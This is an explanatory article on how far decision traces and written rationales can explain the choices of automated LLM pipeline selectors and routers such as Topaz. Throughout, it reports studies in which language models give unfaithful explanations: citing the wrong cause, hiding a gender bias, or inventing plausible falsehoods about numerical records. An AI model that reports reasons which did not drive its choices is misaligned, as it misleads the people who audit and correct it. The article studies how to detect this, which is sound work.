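# Explaining automated LLM pipeline design choices with decision traces and counterfactuals: what such explanations can and cannot show

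## What an automated pipeline designer chooses and what an explanation must answer

A language-model pipeline is a program of several steps, at least one of them a call to a language model, that together perform a task. Engineers used to choose the models, prompts, search tools and order of steps by hand. Automated systems, called selectors here, now make many of these choices. A selector can also record each choice, along with the options it compared, their scores, a written reason, a stated confidence and a predicted result. People who run the pipeline use these records to find out why they have this pipeline and not another. How much they can learn from them depends on how the selector works and which "why" question they are asking.

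A company that wants to answer staff questions from its own documents would usually use a design called retrieval-augmented generation. A simple version has four replaceable components. A retriever searches the documents and returns perhaps twenty passages. A reranker compares those passages with the question more closely and moves the best ones to the top. An answering model writes a reply from the top few. A checker, which is a second model call, compares the reply with the passages and sends it back if a claim has no support.

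Suppose the company has three retrievers to choose from, three reranker settings (none, small, large), four answering models, and a checker that is on or off. That makes 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 72 pipelines, and testing each on 500 questions takes 36,000 runs. Real systems have more options. *RAG-NIMBF* (Hart and Weeger, 2026) lists six answering models and five other settings with two values each, which gives 192 pipelines, and tests only some of them. *Agentic AutoRAG* (Strand, Jakob and colleagues, 2026) has 13 embedding models (the part of a retriever that turns text into numbers for comparison), 5 reranker choices and 35 answering models for its selector to choose from, which gives 2,275 combinations. The options for splitting documents, indexing them and rewriting the query bring the total to roughly 580,000, not counting settings that vary continuously.

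The number matters more because the parts interact, so an engineer cannot simply pick the best part at each step. Hart and Weeger found that a more detailed prompt made answers follow the retrieved passages more closely, by 10 to 13 percentage points on three answering models but by almost nothing on a fourth. *RAG-Stack* (2026) reports that query expansion, which adds rewritten versions of the user's question to the search, improved quality only in some configurations, and that a larger answering model did not always help. The claim that a reranker is good is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the rest of the pipeline.

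### How a selector decides

The simplest selector is a scoring formula. It scores each option using information already available and picks the highest, without running anything. Strand and colleagues built one for comparison, called KB Greedy, which picks the top-rated option for every step from a table of public benchmark rankings. *Explainable Model Routing for Agentic Workflows* (Okamoto, Erol and Riedl, 2026) presents Topaz, which assigns models to subtasks by weighing a skill-match score against a price. Anyone who has the formula and its inputs can recompute the choice.

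Other selectors search by running a candidate pipeline on test questions, recording its score and using the scores so far to pick the next candidate. Bayesian optimisation, for instance, fits a statistical model of which settings have gone with high scores and tries more pipelines like those. Since every run costs money, some researchers predict a pipeline's performance instead of measuring it. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *GNNs as Predictors of Agentic Workflow Performances*, represent a pipeline as a graph, with model calls as nodes and the flow of information as edges, and train a small neural network to estimate from the graph and the task whether the pipeline will succeed. Both approaches choose a pipeline using a single number for the whole pipeline, which doesn't show how the pipeline achieved it.

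A language model can also do the selecting, by reading what went wrong and editing the pipeline. In the main system of Strand and colleagues, the software checks after each trial whether the pipeline retrieved the passages that contain the answer. It attributes a failure to retrieval if those passages were missing, and to the answering model if they were present but the answer was still wrong. One language model condenses these failures into a short diagnosis. Another reads the diagnosis, the table of rankings and prices, and the pipelines already tried, then names the next pipeline and gives a written rationale for the choice.

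Some systems give the model more freedom. *FlowBot* (2026) describes two such systems. AFlow represents the pipeline as code and searches over edits to it, while ADAS has a model invent new building blocks. The edits can also change the layer of tools, memory, permissions and checks around a model, which *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness.

This kind of selector produces the most readable reasons, but they need the most checking. The same kind of model writes both the choice and the reason, and nothing in the mechanism forces the reason to report what produced the choice. Strand and colleagues removed the diagnosis and the rankings table, so the model saw only past pipelines and their scores. Accuracy on three sets of questions that require combining several facts fell from 0.825 to 0.819, from 0.790 to 0.780 and from 0.330 to 0.298. The selector kept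 most of its accuracy without the material that a rationale would naturally cite. These averages don't show whether the individual choices stayed the same.

### A decision trace, field by field

A decision trace is the stored record of a choice, and its contents vary with the selector. One AFlow trace in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) holds the score of each round, the types of step in each pipeline, and which pipeline each new one came from. The best score, 0.90, came in round 16. The trace is a good record of what happened, but it has no field for the reason behind each choice.

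The trace below is invented so that every field has an entry. Its selector searches by testing pipelines, then picks the one with the most correct answers among those that cost no more than 2 cents per question. A language model then reads the log and writes the reason for the choice.

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Task | Answer staff questions from 4,000 company documents |
| Inputs | 500 test questions with known answers; a price list; a limit of 2 cents per question |
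| Options considered | **A**: embedding search, large reranker, medium answering model, checker on. **B**: keyword search, no reranker, medium answering model, checker on. **C**: keyword search, small reranker, small answering model, checker off |
| Scores | A 82% correct at 1.6 cents; B 72% at 1.3 cents; C 61% at 0.5 cents |
| Choice and margin | A, ahead of the runner-up by 10 percentage points |
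| Written reason | "A had the highest accuracy within the price limit. Its reranker lifts accuracy by moving the right passage to the top." |
| Confidence | 90% that A will beat B on new questions |
| Prediction | A will answer 80% of next month's questions correctly |
| Outcome | On 300 questions the next month: A 79%, B 70% |
| Replacement test | A without its reranker, run after the choice: 82% correct at 1.3 cents |

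### Three questions in one "because"

The written reason in this trace has two sentences, which answer different questions. The first, "A had the highest accuracy within the price limit", gives the cause of the selector's choice. It is correct because the rule uses only accuracy and price. It also supports a counterfactual about the choice, a statement of what the selector would have chosen if one of its inputs had been different. For example, if B had scored 85%, the selector would have chosen B. A reader can check this quickly by changing B's score and reapplying the rule, without running any pipeline.

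The second sentence, "Its reranker lifts accuracy," is a claim about what causes A's performance, and it is wrong. A and B differ in both retriever and reranker, and the model that wrote the reason credited the wrong one. A still scores 82% without its reranker. The only remaining difference from B is the retriever, so the ten-point gap comes from embedding search. The claim about the reranker implied a counterfactual about performance, which is a statement of how well the pipeline would have done with a different component. Only running the altered pipeline could test it. A manager who verifies the first sentence and then trusts the second will keep paying 0.3 cents a question for a reranker that doesn't improve accuracy.

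A user may also ask whether another pipeline would have done better. If the money saved on the reranker went towards the large answering model, for example, the pipeline might score 87% at 1.9 cents. The trace has no entry for that pipeline because the selector tested only 3 of the 72. "Best" in a trace means best of those tried, and those tried are not a fair sample. Lindauer, Karl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that automated search favours configurations that perform well, which biases its records when someone wants to learn how a setting behaves in general. Hart and Weeger designed their framework to run every combination because an optimiser would find a good pipeline but leave the interactions between parts unobserved.

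Experimental results also show that an explanation can give the true reason for a choice without showing how well the pipeline performs. KB Greedy picks each part because it has the highest rating. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that link facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs, its pipeline reached an accuracy of 0.702, as graded by a judge model, while random search reached 0.774. On MultiHop-RAG, which uses news articles, the figures were 0.544 and 0.706. Random search tested 30 pipelines and kept the best, so top-rated parts are not necessarily worse than arbitrary ones. Still, even a complete and honest explanation of how KB Greedy chose would not have revealed the shortfall to its owner. Okamoto and colleagues make the same distinction for Topaz, whose explanations cover which model it selected and not how that model then behaves.

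These questions arose earlier in automated machine learning, which selects the steps and settings of conventional prediction models. *ATMSeer* (2019) describes users who doubted the results because they could not see which models the search had tried. Lindauer and colleagues treat understanding why a system chose a pipeline as a separate problem from interpreting the resulting model. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, found that most automated machine learning tools still reveal little about their learning process.

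### What makes an explanation faithful

An explanation of a choice is faithful if it names the factors that caused the choice, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating the two. They argue that human judges cannot rate faithfulness, because people who already understood how the model decided would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would help users make better decisions without showing how the system reached its answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also treats usefulness as a third property, separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

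Researchers have not settled whether more plausible explanations tend to be more faithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation on two datasets but cautions that the sample was small. It compared different models, and larger models did better on both measures. That correlation could arise even if, within any one model, the more plausible explanations were no more faithful than the less plausible ones. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, found no correlation between plausibility and their own measure, which is based on prediction.

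That measure comes from research on counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation helps an observer predict behaviour on altered inputs. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer yes for penguins. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader. Chen and colleagues measured how often such expectations were correct. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the share was about 80% on two-way choices, where random guessing would be right half the time.

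A bare percentage hides how much the observer could have predicted anyway. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore sets out a test in two phases, one without the explanation and one with it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the difference into a fraction of the possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

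In the document example, an observer would see the trace and then guess the selector's choice under altered prices and scores. If the observer got 60% right without the written reason and 80% with it, the gain would be 0.20 / 0.40, or one half. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on judgements about patients, employees and moral dilemmas, not pipelines, and measured gains of 11% to 37%. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five of their predictor models to the wrong answer. The gain also depends on who is predicting. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), explanations raised a weaker judge model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15.

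An explanation can also predict choices well by citing a factor that only correlates with the cause. If every high-scoring pipeline in a log happens to include a reranker, then "it chose A for its reranker" will predict many choices correctly, although the selection rule doesn't depend on rerankers. Telling a cause from a correlate requires an intervention that changes one factor and holds everything else fixed. The choice should change if the explanation cites that factor as a cause, and stay the same if the explanation leaves it out. Jacovi and Goldberg describe both tests for text classifiers, where erasing the words marked as important should change the decision and erasing the unimportant ones should not.

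Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) show in *Walk the Talk?* that a model's explanations can omit a factor that influences its answers. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, and it preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. Its explanations cited skills, traits and age, but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, the model switched candidates and again preferred the woman, 70% of the time. The researchers use such tests to compute a graded faithfulness score. For each factor, they estimate how much changing it shifts the model's answers and how often the explanations present it as an influence. The score is the correlation between these two estimates.

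In the invented trace, the claim about accuracy passes because the rule picks B if A's score drops to 65%, but still picks A if A is renamed or listed last. When the selector is a language model, renaming and reordering the options are worth testing, because a familiar brand name or a place at the top of the list might sway it. These tests need many repetitions, since the same model can choose differently on identical inputs.

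A choice that does not change is harder to interpret than one that does. If a pipeline is both too expensive and too inaccurate, it will lose even after the price limit is raised, although its price alone was enough to exclude it. Mayne and colleagues similarly object that tests that vary one factor at a time miss how factors combine, and they compare real cases that differ in up to two features. They also warn against artificial edits, having found that one automated method produced medically inconsistent patients. A price list on which the largest model costs the least could cause the same problem by leading a language-model selector to make a choice it would never make at real prices.

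## Explanations built from the selector's own scores

Tests like these are easiest when the selector is a formula, as in Topaz, which weighs skill match against price. A language model then turns Topaz's scores into a short explanation for the developer. Okamoto and colleagues published the formulas, the prompts and most of the numbers, so readers can compare each explanation with the calculation behind it. The arithmetic is mostly correct to three decimal places, but the explanations describe parts of it incorrectly and omit several inputs that determine the close decisions.

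### From benchmark scores to a chosen model

Topaz describes models and tasks in terms of the same eight skills, among them logical reasoning, tool use, writing quality and summarisation. The model profiles come from ten public benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reads a description of each benchmark and divides a total weight of 1 among the skills it tests. BFCL, for example, tests whether a model can call software functions correctly, and it has a weight of 0.70 for tool use and 0.15 each for logical reasoning and instruction following. Topaz divides each model's benchmark score by the best score among the candidates, then takes a weighted average over the benchmarks:

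capability = Σ (relative score × benchmark's weight for the skill) / Σ (benchmark's weight for the skill)

BFCL makes up 54% of the tool-use figure. The rest is split equally between SWE-bench, a set of software repair problems, and Search Arena, where people vote on answers that use web search.

Gemini 3 Flash also writes the task profiles. It uses the developer's description of a subtask to assign weights, summing to 1, to the skills the subtask needs. These weights are the subtask's requirements. In a separate prompt, it receives all the subtasks together and estimates each one's complexity, quality sensitivity (how much an error would matter) and likely amounts of input and output text. It is instructed to rate subtasks relative to each other, so adding a harder subtask can change the existing ratings. Developers can adjust the quality sensitivity.

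The match score measures how well a model's capabilities cover a subtask's requirements:

match = Σ min(1, capability / (complexity × requirement)) × requirement

The fraction is the share of the requirement that the model meets. The minimum stops it at 1, so a model earns nothing for exceeding what the subtask needs. Multiplying the requirement into the minimum gives an equivalent form that is easier to read:

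match = Σ min(requirement, capability / complexity)

Each skill contributes the smaller of two numbers, so raising a requirement above capability divided by complexity has no effect on that skill's contribution. Topaz multiplies every capability by 0.2 before taking the smaller number. Without this scaling, most models would fully meet most requirements and their scores would be identical.

The cost penalty starts from a blended price per token, weighted by the expected shares of input and output. Topaz rescales it so that the cheapest candidate gets 0 and the most expensive gets 1. For each subtask it then picks the model with the highest value of

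objective = q × max(1 − c, 0.01) × match − c × max(1 − q, 0.01) × cost penalty

where q is the subtask's quality sensitivity and c is the cost sensitivity that the developer sets for the whole pipeline. The floor of 0.01 keeps a setting of 1 from reducing the opposite weight to zero. Topaz can also work to a fixed budget, in which case it looks for the affordable combination of models with the highest total of q × match.

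A log stores the settings, the subtask specifications, the winning model, and every model's match score, cost penalty and objective. Gemini 3 Flash turns the log into three or four sentences. It is instructed to say which skills were most relevant and not to use formulas, variables or raw numbers.

The evidence is a case study of one pipeline, which handles customer-support tickets in six subtasks and has five candidate models. Okamoto and colleagues report no test with developers and no measurement of how well the resulting pipelines handled tickets.

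### One close decision, recomputed

The Technical Diagnosis subtask has the highest complexity in the pipeline, 0.95, and a quality sensitivity of 1. At a cost sensitivity of 0.5, the match therefore has a weight of 0.5 and the cost penalty a weight of only 0.005. The table shows the calculation for the two leading models. For example, Claude's entry for logical reasoning is 0.2 × 0.966 / 0.95 = 0.203.

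| | Requirement | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 0.40 | 0.203 | 0.208 |
| Tool use | 0.30 | 0.208 | 0.201 |
| Instruction following | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Summarisation | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Match | | 0.711 | 0.709 |
| Match × 0.5 | | 0.3557 | 0.3543 |
| Cost penalty × 0.005 | | 0.0050 | 0.0007 |
| Objective | | 0.351 | 0.354 |

The totals agree with the published ones. Claude matches the task slightly better, but Gemini costs less. The formula also gives exact counterfactuals about the choice. For example, with the published penalties, the selector would choose Claude at any cost sensitivity below about 0.24. An explanation that reported these facts would be faithful.

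The requirements for logical reasoning (0.40) and tool use (0.30) are harder to interpret, because they look like importance weights but the difference between them has no effect on this subtask. No model's scaled capability divided by complexity exceeds 0.21, so every model falls short of both requirements, and swapping them would leave all five match scores unchanged. An ordinary weighted average, which multiplies each capability by its requirement, would put Gemini ahead of Claude on quality by 0.979 to 0.973. Claude's lead in match score therefore comes from the formula as much as from the two models' profiles.

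### Inputs that decide without appearing in the explanation

Okamoto and colleagues tried nine values for the scaling factor and chose 0.2 by hand. The table shows which model each value would select for Technical Diagnosis. The selections were calculated from the published profiles and do not appear in the paper.

| Scaling factor | Choice at cost sensitivity 0 | Choice at cost sensitivity 0.5 |
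|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Gemini | Gemini |
| 0.2 (used) | Claude | Gemini |
| 0.3 | Gemini | Gemini |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | Tie of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 | Gemini |
| 0.7 to 1.0 | Tie of all five | Mistral Small 3.1 |

At cost sensitivity 0.5, the selection switches from Gemini to Llama 4 Maverick at a scaling factor of about 0.605, and from Llama to Mistral at about 0.657. Llama and Mistral are both cheap models, and they win once the factor is high enough for them to meet the requirements fully or almost fully. At cost sensitivity 0, Claude is the sole winner only for factors between about 0.195 and 0.292, and the factor in use is close to the lower end of that range.

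The paper's rule is to choose the smallest factor that separates the models' scores meaningfully without letting more than one model per task reach a full match of 1. The chosen value of 0.2 breaks this rule, because all five models have a full match on two of the six subtasks, Ticket Classification and Escalation Summary. At 0.1, no model has a full match on any subtask. Okamoto and colleagues argue that a hand-set constant is easier to audit than a learned scaling, and they are right that anyone with the paper can repeat these calculations. But the log's listed contents don't include the factor, so a developer who saw only the log and the explanation would have no reason to ask about it.

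The paper's listed prices do not reproduce its published cost penalty for Gemini on Technical Diagnosis. With Claude at the listed $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the penalty would be 0.436. The published penalty is 0.144, which fits Claude prices of $15 and $75. Recomputing all 30 published choices (six subtasks at five cost sensitivities) with the listed prices changes three of them. One is Technical Diagnosis at cost sensitivity 1, which switches from Gemini to Mistral. The paper uses the Gemini choice as its example of a task so demanding that it keeps a strong model even when cost matters most.

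The mismatch also affects an explanation that Gemini 3 Flash wrote for a budget of $50 per 1,000 runs. It said Topaz had excluded models like Claude Opus to avoid exceeding the budget. At the listed prices, the chosen pipeline costs about $36, and using Claude for Technical Diagnosis would raise that to about $48.50, still within the budget. But at $15 and $75, Claude would have been too expensive. The explanation may therefore give the true reason for the choice and still mislead the developer about what $50 can buy.

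Models that Topaz never selects can also affect its choices, because the penalty depends on the most expensive candidate. At the listed prices and a cost sensitivity of 0.5, adding a sixth model with a blended price above about $18.40 per million tokens would shrink the gap between Claude's penalty and Gemini's enough for Claude to win Technical Diagnosis, even if no subtask used the new model. An explanation that compared only the winner and the runner-up would leave out the cause of the switch.

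Some of the skill scores are questionable because Topaz computes them by dividing Elo ratings by the top rating. Elo is a scale from chess that converts wins and losses into points, and only the differences between ratings are meaningful. A model 190 points below the leader's 1,481 would lose about three comparisons in four and still get a relative score of 0.87. The two benchmarks that use Elo are the ones that measure writing quality, so weaker models look closer to the leaders in writing than in, say, mathematics.

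The task ratings can be just as decisive. With the published penalties and a cost sensitivity of 1, the selector picks Gemini for Technical Diagnosis only because the quality sensitivity is above about 0.986. Below that, it would pick Mistral. A language model proposes such ratings with one sentence of justification, which is not among the listed log contents.

### The explanations against the numbers

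At cost sensitivity 0, Topaz chooses models by match alone. In its explanation for that setting, Gemini 3 Flash wrote that Topaz had chosen Claude for "the most complex tasks", Technical Diagnosis and Knowledge Base Search, because of its superior logical reasoning and tool use. But Claude's profile score for logical reasoning is 0.966, lower than Gemini's 0.988. On Technical Diagnosis, Claude loses 0.005 to Gemini on logical reasoning and gains 0.007 on tool use, so tool use decided the choice. Knowledge Base Search doesn't require logical reasoning at all, and it ranks fourth of the six tasks in complexity. For Technical Diagnosis, an appendix table correctly states that Claude has the highest match for logical reasoning and tool use combined.

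In the same explanation, Gemini wins Ticket Classification because it fully met the required skills, but all five models did. Topaz broke the tie by comparing match scores without the cap, so its choice depended on surplus capability, which adds nothing to the score under its own formula. Mistral had the same capped score and costs a twentieth as much as Gemini for input and a fortieth as much for output. A developer who knew about the tie would probably choose Mistral, and Topaz also chooses it once the cost sensitivity reaches 0.05.

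At cost sensitivity 0.5, the explanation gives two reasons for choosing Gemini on the high-complexity tasks. The first, that Gemini had a better cost-to-performance ratio than Claude, is correct. The second is that Gemini had the strongest alignment with the critical skills, but Claude had the higher match on Technical Diagnosis.

Gemini 3 Flash did better at cost sensitivity 1, where it wrote that Topaz had accepted weaker mathematical ability on Refund Calculation to save money. Mistral's match there is about 0.46, compared with 0.70 for Gemini. The generated text is more accurate here than the paper's discussion, which attributes the savings to cheaper models fully meeting the requirements rather than to hidden losses of quality.

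The design of the log and the prompt may explain some of these errors. The listed log contents include one match score per model and subtask but none for individual skills. If the log holds nothing more, Gemini 3 Flash had to infer the decisive skills from the task names and its general knowledge of the models. The prompt also suggests an explanation in which a complex task needs a model with a particular strength. That explanation fits Technical Diagnosis and makes a tie difficult to report.

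Okamoto and colleagues argue that their explanations "reflect actual decision logic" because they derive from real match scores and cost penalties. This is true of the scores, but not necessarily of the sentences a language model writes about them, since the model can name the wrong skill or give a reason where there was only a tie. Even a correct sentence would leave the scaling factor, the prices and the task ratings unexplained.

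### How often models misreport a numerical record

A handful of explanations of one pipeline can't show how common such errors are. Larger samples come from research on conventional prediction models, where language models put SHAP values into words. SHAP divides a prediction into signed contributions, one for each input. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that the length of the loan counted against the application and the credit history counted in its favour. Writing these explanations resembles Topaz's last step, although the readers are applicants rather than developers.

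In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, remedial classes and law school admission. Another model extracted the claims from each explanation, and the researchers compared them with the SHAP values. The five models correctly stated the direction of an input's influence between 71% (GPT-4o mini) and 99% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the time. They ranked the inputs correctly 73% to 92% of the time and stated the inputs' values correctly 93% to nearly 100% of the time.

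In 86% of the errors in direction, the model presented a factor that had helped the applicant as a reason for the rejection. GPT-4o mini did this in 37 of 39 cases where an employee had one to five years of experience, apparently because it associated short experience with rejection. In some cases where all of the top factors favoured the student and the record offered no obvious reason for the decision, two of the Mistral models invented one, such as past difficulties for students who had never failed a class. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. The explanation of the Ticket Classification tie is a milder case because its statement about Gemini is true but doesn't account for the choice.

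*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) found at least one error in 31 of 100 texts by an older DeepSeek model. The study deliberately used the worst of four runs, to leave room for improvement. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) reports an audited credit explanation that reversed the direction of three of the four factors in the prompt. This is a single case from a small model, phi-2, but its instructions, like Topaz's, were to avoid numerals and name the important factors.

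Language models are much better at restating facts. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine models short database entries to turn into sentences. Some entries were true, and in others the researchers had replaced details with false ones. On a five-point scale of fidelity to the entry, the large models averaged 4.94 for true entries and 4.92 for false ones. The weak point in explanations therefore seems to be interpreting the record, which means deciding what mattered most and in which direction. Explanations of a selector's choice consist largely of such judgements.

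One remedy is to compute the reasons first and leave only the wording to the language model. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) does this for scheduling software. When a user asks why the schedule doesn't include some alternative, the system adds the alternative as a constraint and looks for a schedule that satisfies it and is at least as good as the recommended one. If no such schedule exists, a solver can extract a minimal set of conflicting constraints. Templates translate these into plain statements, and the language model writes the answer from them. The answers contained more of the relevant reasons and fewer errors than those written without this structure. The equivalent for Topaz would be simple, because subtraction gives the contribution of every skill and of the cost penalty. For Technical Diagnosis at cost sensitivity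 0.5, the language model would only have to report that Claude's advantage in tool use was too small to make up for its cost.

Checking the text afterwards also helps. He and Martens had a language model extract the stated rank, direction and value of each factor, compared them with the record by a fixed rule, and sent any errors back for rewriting. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, two rounds of rewriting reduced the number of faulty texts from 30 to 3. Adding detailed advice on how to fix each error left 8 or 9 faulty texts. Versions that also asked for smoother prose ranked the factors less accurately on four of the five datasets.

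*Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) sets out a stricter audit, which requires the stated contributions to add up to the stated total and every number in the text to match one in the record. Topaz's explanations could not be audited this way because the prompt forbids raw numbers. That rule presumably makes the explanations easier to read, but it also removes what a program could check most easily.

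A weaker test checks only whether the text depends on the record. *DISSOLVR* (2026), which describes a system that predicts how well chemicals dissolve, compares explanations for a trained model with explanations for an untrained one with random settings. The two sets had little in common across 30 cases, which the paper takes as proof that the language model keeps strictly to the evidence. The result shows that the language model wasn't reciting general chemistry, but the explanations could still be wrong, since a text can change whenever the numbers change and still report their signs backwards. For Topaz, a comparable test would swap Claude's and Gemini's scores in the log and check whether the stated reasons changed with them.

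### Other routers with readable inputs

Several other routers (systems that assign models) are meant to explain their choices through readable skills or features. They differ in how much of the decision those features control.

*Trust by Design* (Okamoto, Erol and Matlin, 2026) proposes a router called BELLA that filters models by skill before comparing them. A critic model reads other models' answers to benchmark questions and lists the skills that each answer demonstrated or lacked. After grouping similar skills, BELLA records how often each model showed a skill when a question required it. A model must reach a minimum level in every required skill, and BELLA then picks the one with the best predicted performance within the budget. Strong tool use therefore can't make up for weaker logical reasoning at the filtering stage, as it can in Topaz. This means BELLA can give a definite reason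 for rejecting a model, such as a score below the minimum in temporal reasoning. The reason for choosing among the models that pass the filter is less clear, because it depends on the performance estimate. BELLA is also still a design, and the paper reports no results. It lists the reliability of the critic and the stability of the skill groups as open questions.

Agrawal and Gupta (2025) tested *LLMRank* more thoroughly as a router than as a source of explanations. It extracts readable features from each request, such as the type of task and the number of reasoning steps, and uses a neural network trained to rank 11 models. The version that ignores cost achieved 89.2% of the quality of a perfect selector. But the network also receives a numerical encoding of the request's full text, so its choice may depend on something that no readable feature captures. Agrawal and Gupta say that their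 feature attributions explain the router's decisions, but they report neither a method for computing attributions nor any results from one. In their one worked example, the router sent a biology question to Mixtral, and the reason given was that the question required specialised biology knowledge. That reason describes the question and would equally support choosing any other model with biology knowledge.

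*Routesplain* (Štorek, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) trains one network to label a programming request with concepts, such as its programming language, subject area and difficulty, and another to choose among 16 models from those labels alone. The labels are therefore a complete list of what the second network used. Editing a label also shows how it affects the choice. Changing the programming language label raised the probability of selecting the models that are best at the new language by 37 percentage points. Replacing the predicted difficulty with the true value improved the router's accuracy by about 4 points, which identified difficulty as its weakest label. The router performed as well as one with access to the full encoding of the request, so using only labels caused little or no loss of accuracy on these tasks.

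Even so, a list of labels doesn't explain how the second network weighed them, whereas anyone can work out the weighting in Topaz by hand. The labels can also mean something other than their names suggest. Štorek and colleagues define difficulty as the share of candidate models that failed on a request. When Routesplain sends a "difficult" request to an expensive model, the label means that many of the 16 models would probably get the request wrong, regardless of how hard a programmer would find it.

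## Written reasons from language models that design pipelines

A reader can compare an explanation from Topaz with its formula, and one from Routesplain with its complete list of labels. When a language model designs the pipeline, the record usually contains only the model's input, its choice and what it wrote about that choice. Nobody can recompute the choice by hand, so finding out whether the written reason contributed to it requires an experiment.

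### Before or after the choice

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. If the model writes "A is the most accurate pipeline within the price limit" and then "choose A", the first sentence is part of the input that produces the second. If it names A first and explains afterwards, the explanation cannot affect the choice.

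Some logs record the reason for a design change before the result is known. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a neural network designed by an agent, meaning a language model that can edit files and run programs. The agent proposes a change with a written motivation, edits the code, logs the motivation, runs the experiment and then adds an interpretation of the result. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents improved programs that train models. They edited the program first and supplied a one-sentence hypothesis when they submitted it for testing. The settings allowed up to 8,000 tokens of prior reasoning, but the log keeps only a short summary of each proposal. Hindsight can't have shaped the stated motives in either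 system, but that doesn't show that the motives produced the edits.

A reason written before a choice may not cause it, because the prompt can affect both directly. Suppose a model tends to favour whichever pipeline the prompt lists first. If pipeline A is first, this tendency can lead the model to write an argument for A and then choose A. In that case, the model would still choose A if the argument were deleted.

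### Three tests of a written reason

One way to test whether writing a reason affects a language model's choice is to have it choose without writing one. In the document example, the model would be given the same three pipelines, prices and scores, but would have to answer immediately with a letter. If it picks A as often as before, the written reason wasn't needed for that result. If its choices change, writing the reason affected them, though perhaps only because it gave the model more steps of computation.

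Researchers test whether the content of a written reason affects the model's choice by replacing the reason with a wrong one. They insert a sentence such as "B is the most accurate pipeline within the price limit" as though the model had written it, then let the model choose. A switch to B shows that a written reason can change the model's choice. It doesn't show that the model's own reason affected its choice in the original run, since a model may follow any confident statement in its context.

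Neither of these tests works on a reason written after the choice. Corrupting the evidence does. Researchers change a fact that the reason cites, such as A's accuracy in the invented trace, and run the selector again. As before, a choice that stays the same is harder to interpret than one that changes. (Planted-cue tests work in the opposite direction, by adding a hint to the input and checking whether the reason mentions it.)

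In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the removal and replacement tests on household tasks in a text-based simulation, not on pipeline design. They used 400 situations, each with two candidate actions, one from an expert's record and one proposed by a language model. They compared the original Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, with a version they had trained to pick the expert's action.

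| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when writing its own reason | 45.00% | 86.50% |
| Correct without a reason | 46.25% | 80.75% |
| Correct after an inserted wrong reason | 2.25% | 50.75% |
| Took the action that the wrong reason favoured | 81.75% | 28.25% |

The original model was about as accurate without its own reasons as with them, yet an inserted reason determined its action about four times in five. Text can therefore easily steer a model that gains nothing from the reasons it writes itself. Removing the trained model's reasons, however, lowered its accuracy by 5.75 percentage points, a net loss of 23 correct choices out of 400, and inserting a wrong reason lowered it far more. Rationales can thus partly steer actions, but how much depends on the model and its training. These results don't show how often a pipeline designer's reasons drive its choices.

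### Critiques that drive prompt edits

The corrupted-evidence test has a closer match in pipeline design, in methods that rewrite a prompt based on written criticism, which their developers call a textual gradient. In ordinary training, a gradient is a set of numbers used to adjust a model's parameters to reduce its error. The textual version uses three model calls. The first takes a question, the pipeline's answer and the correct answer, and describes how the pipeline's answer should change. The second describes how the prompt should change to produce that better answer, and the third rewrites the prompt accordingly. The log contains an explicit reason for every edit.

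If critiques worked like gradients, wrong answers in the training data would push the prompt in the wrong direction. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three datasets. GPQA Diamond has 198 expert-level multiple-choice science questions. Web of Lies has logic puzzles about which characters are telling the truth, and the right answer is sometimes "unknown". Multistep Arithmetic defines new mathematical operators and asks for calculations with them.

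Each run began with a simple prompt, such as an instruction to answer the question. The system went through 30 training questions once, three at a time, and rewrote the prompt after each batch. In the unvalidated settings, the new prompt always replaced the old one, and the researchers did 30 runs per setting. In the validated settings, the system wrote three new prompts per batch, tried them on 50 other questions, and kept the best only if it beat the current prompt. Because these runs were expensive, the researchers did 5 per setting.

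To corrupt the evidence, the researchers replaced the correct answers that the critiques relied on. They used the next option in the list for GPQA, a random answer for Web of Lies, and the true answer plus a random whole number between −10 and 10 for Multistep Arithmetic. They also tried leaving the answers out. They ran every version with the three calls and with a single call that went directly from the evaluation to a new prompt.

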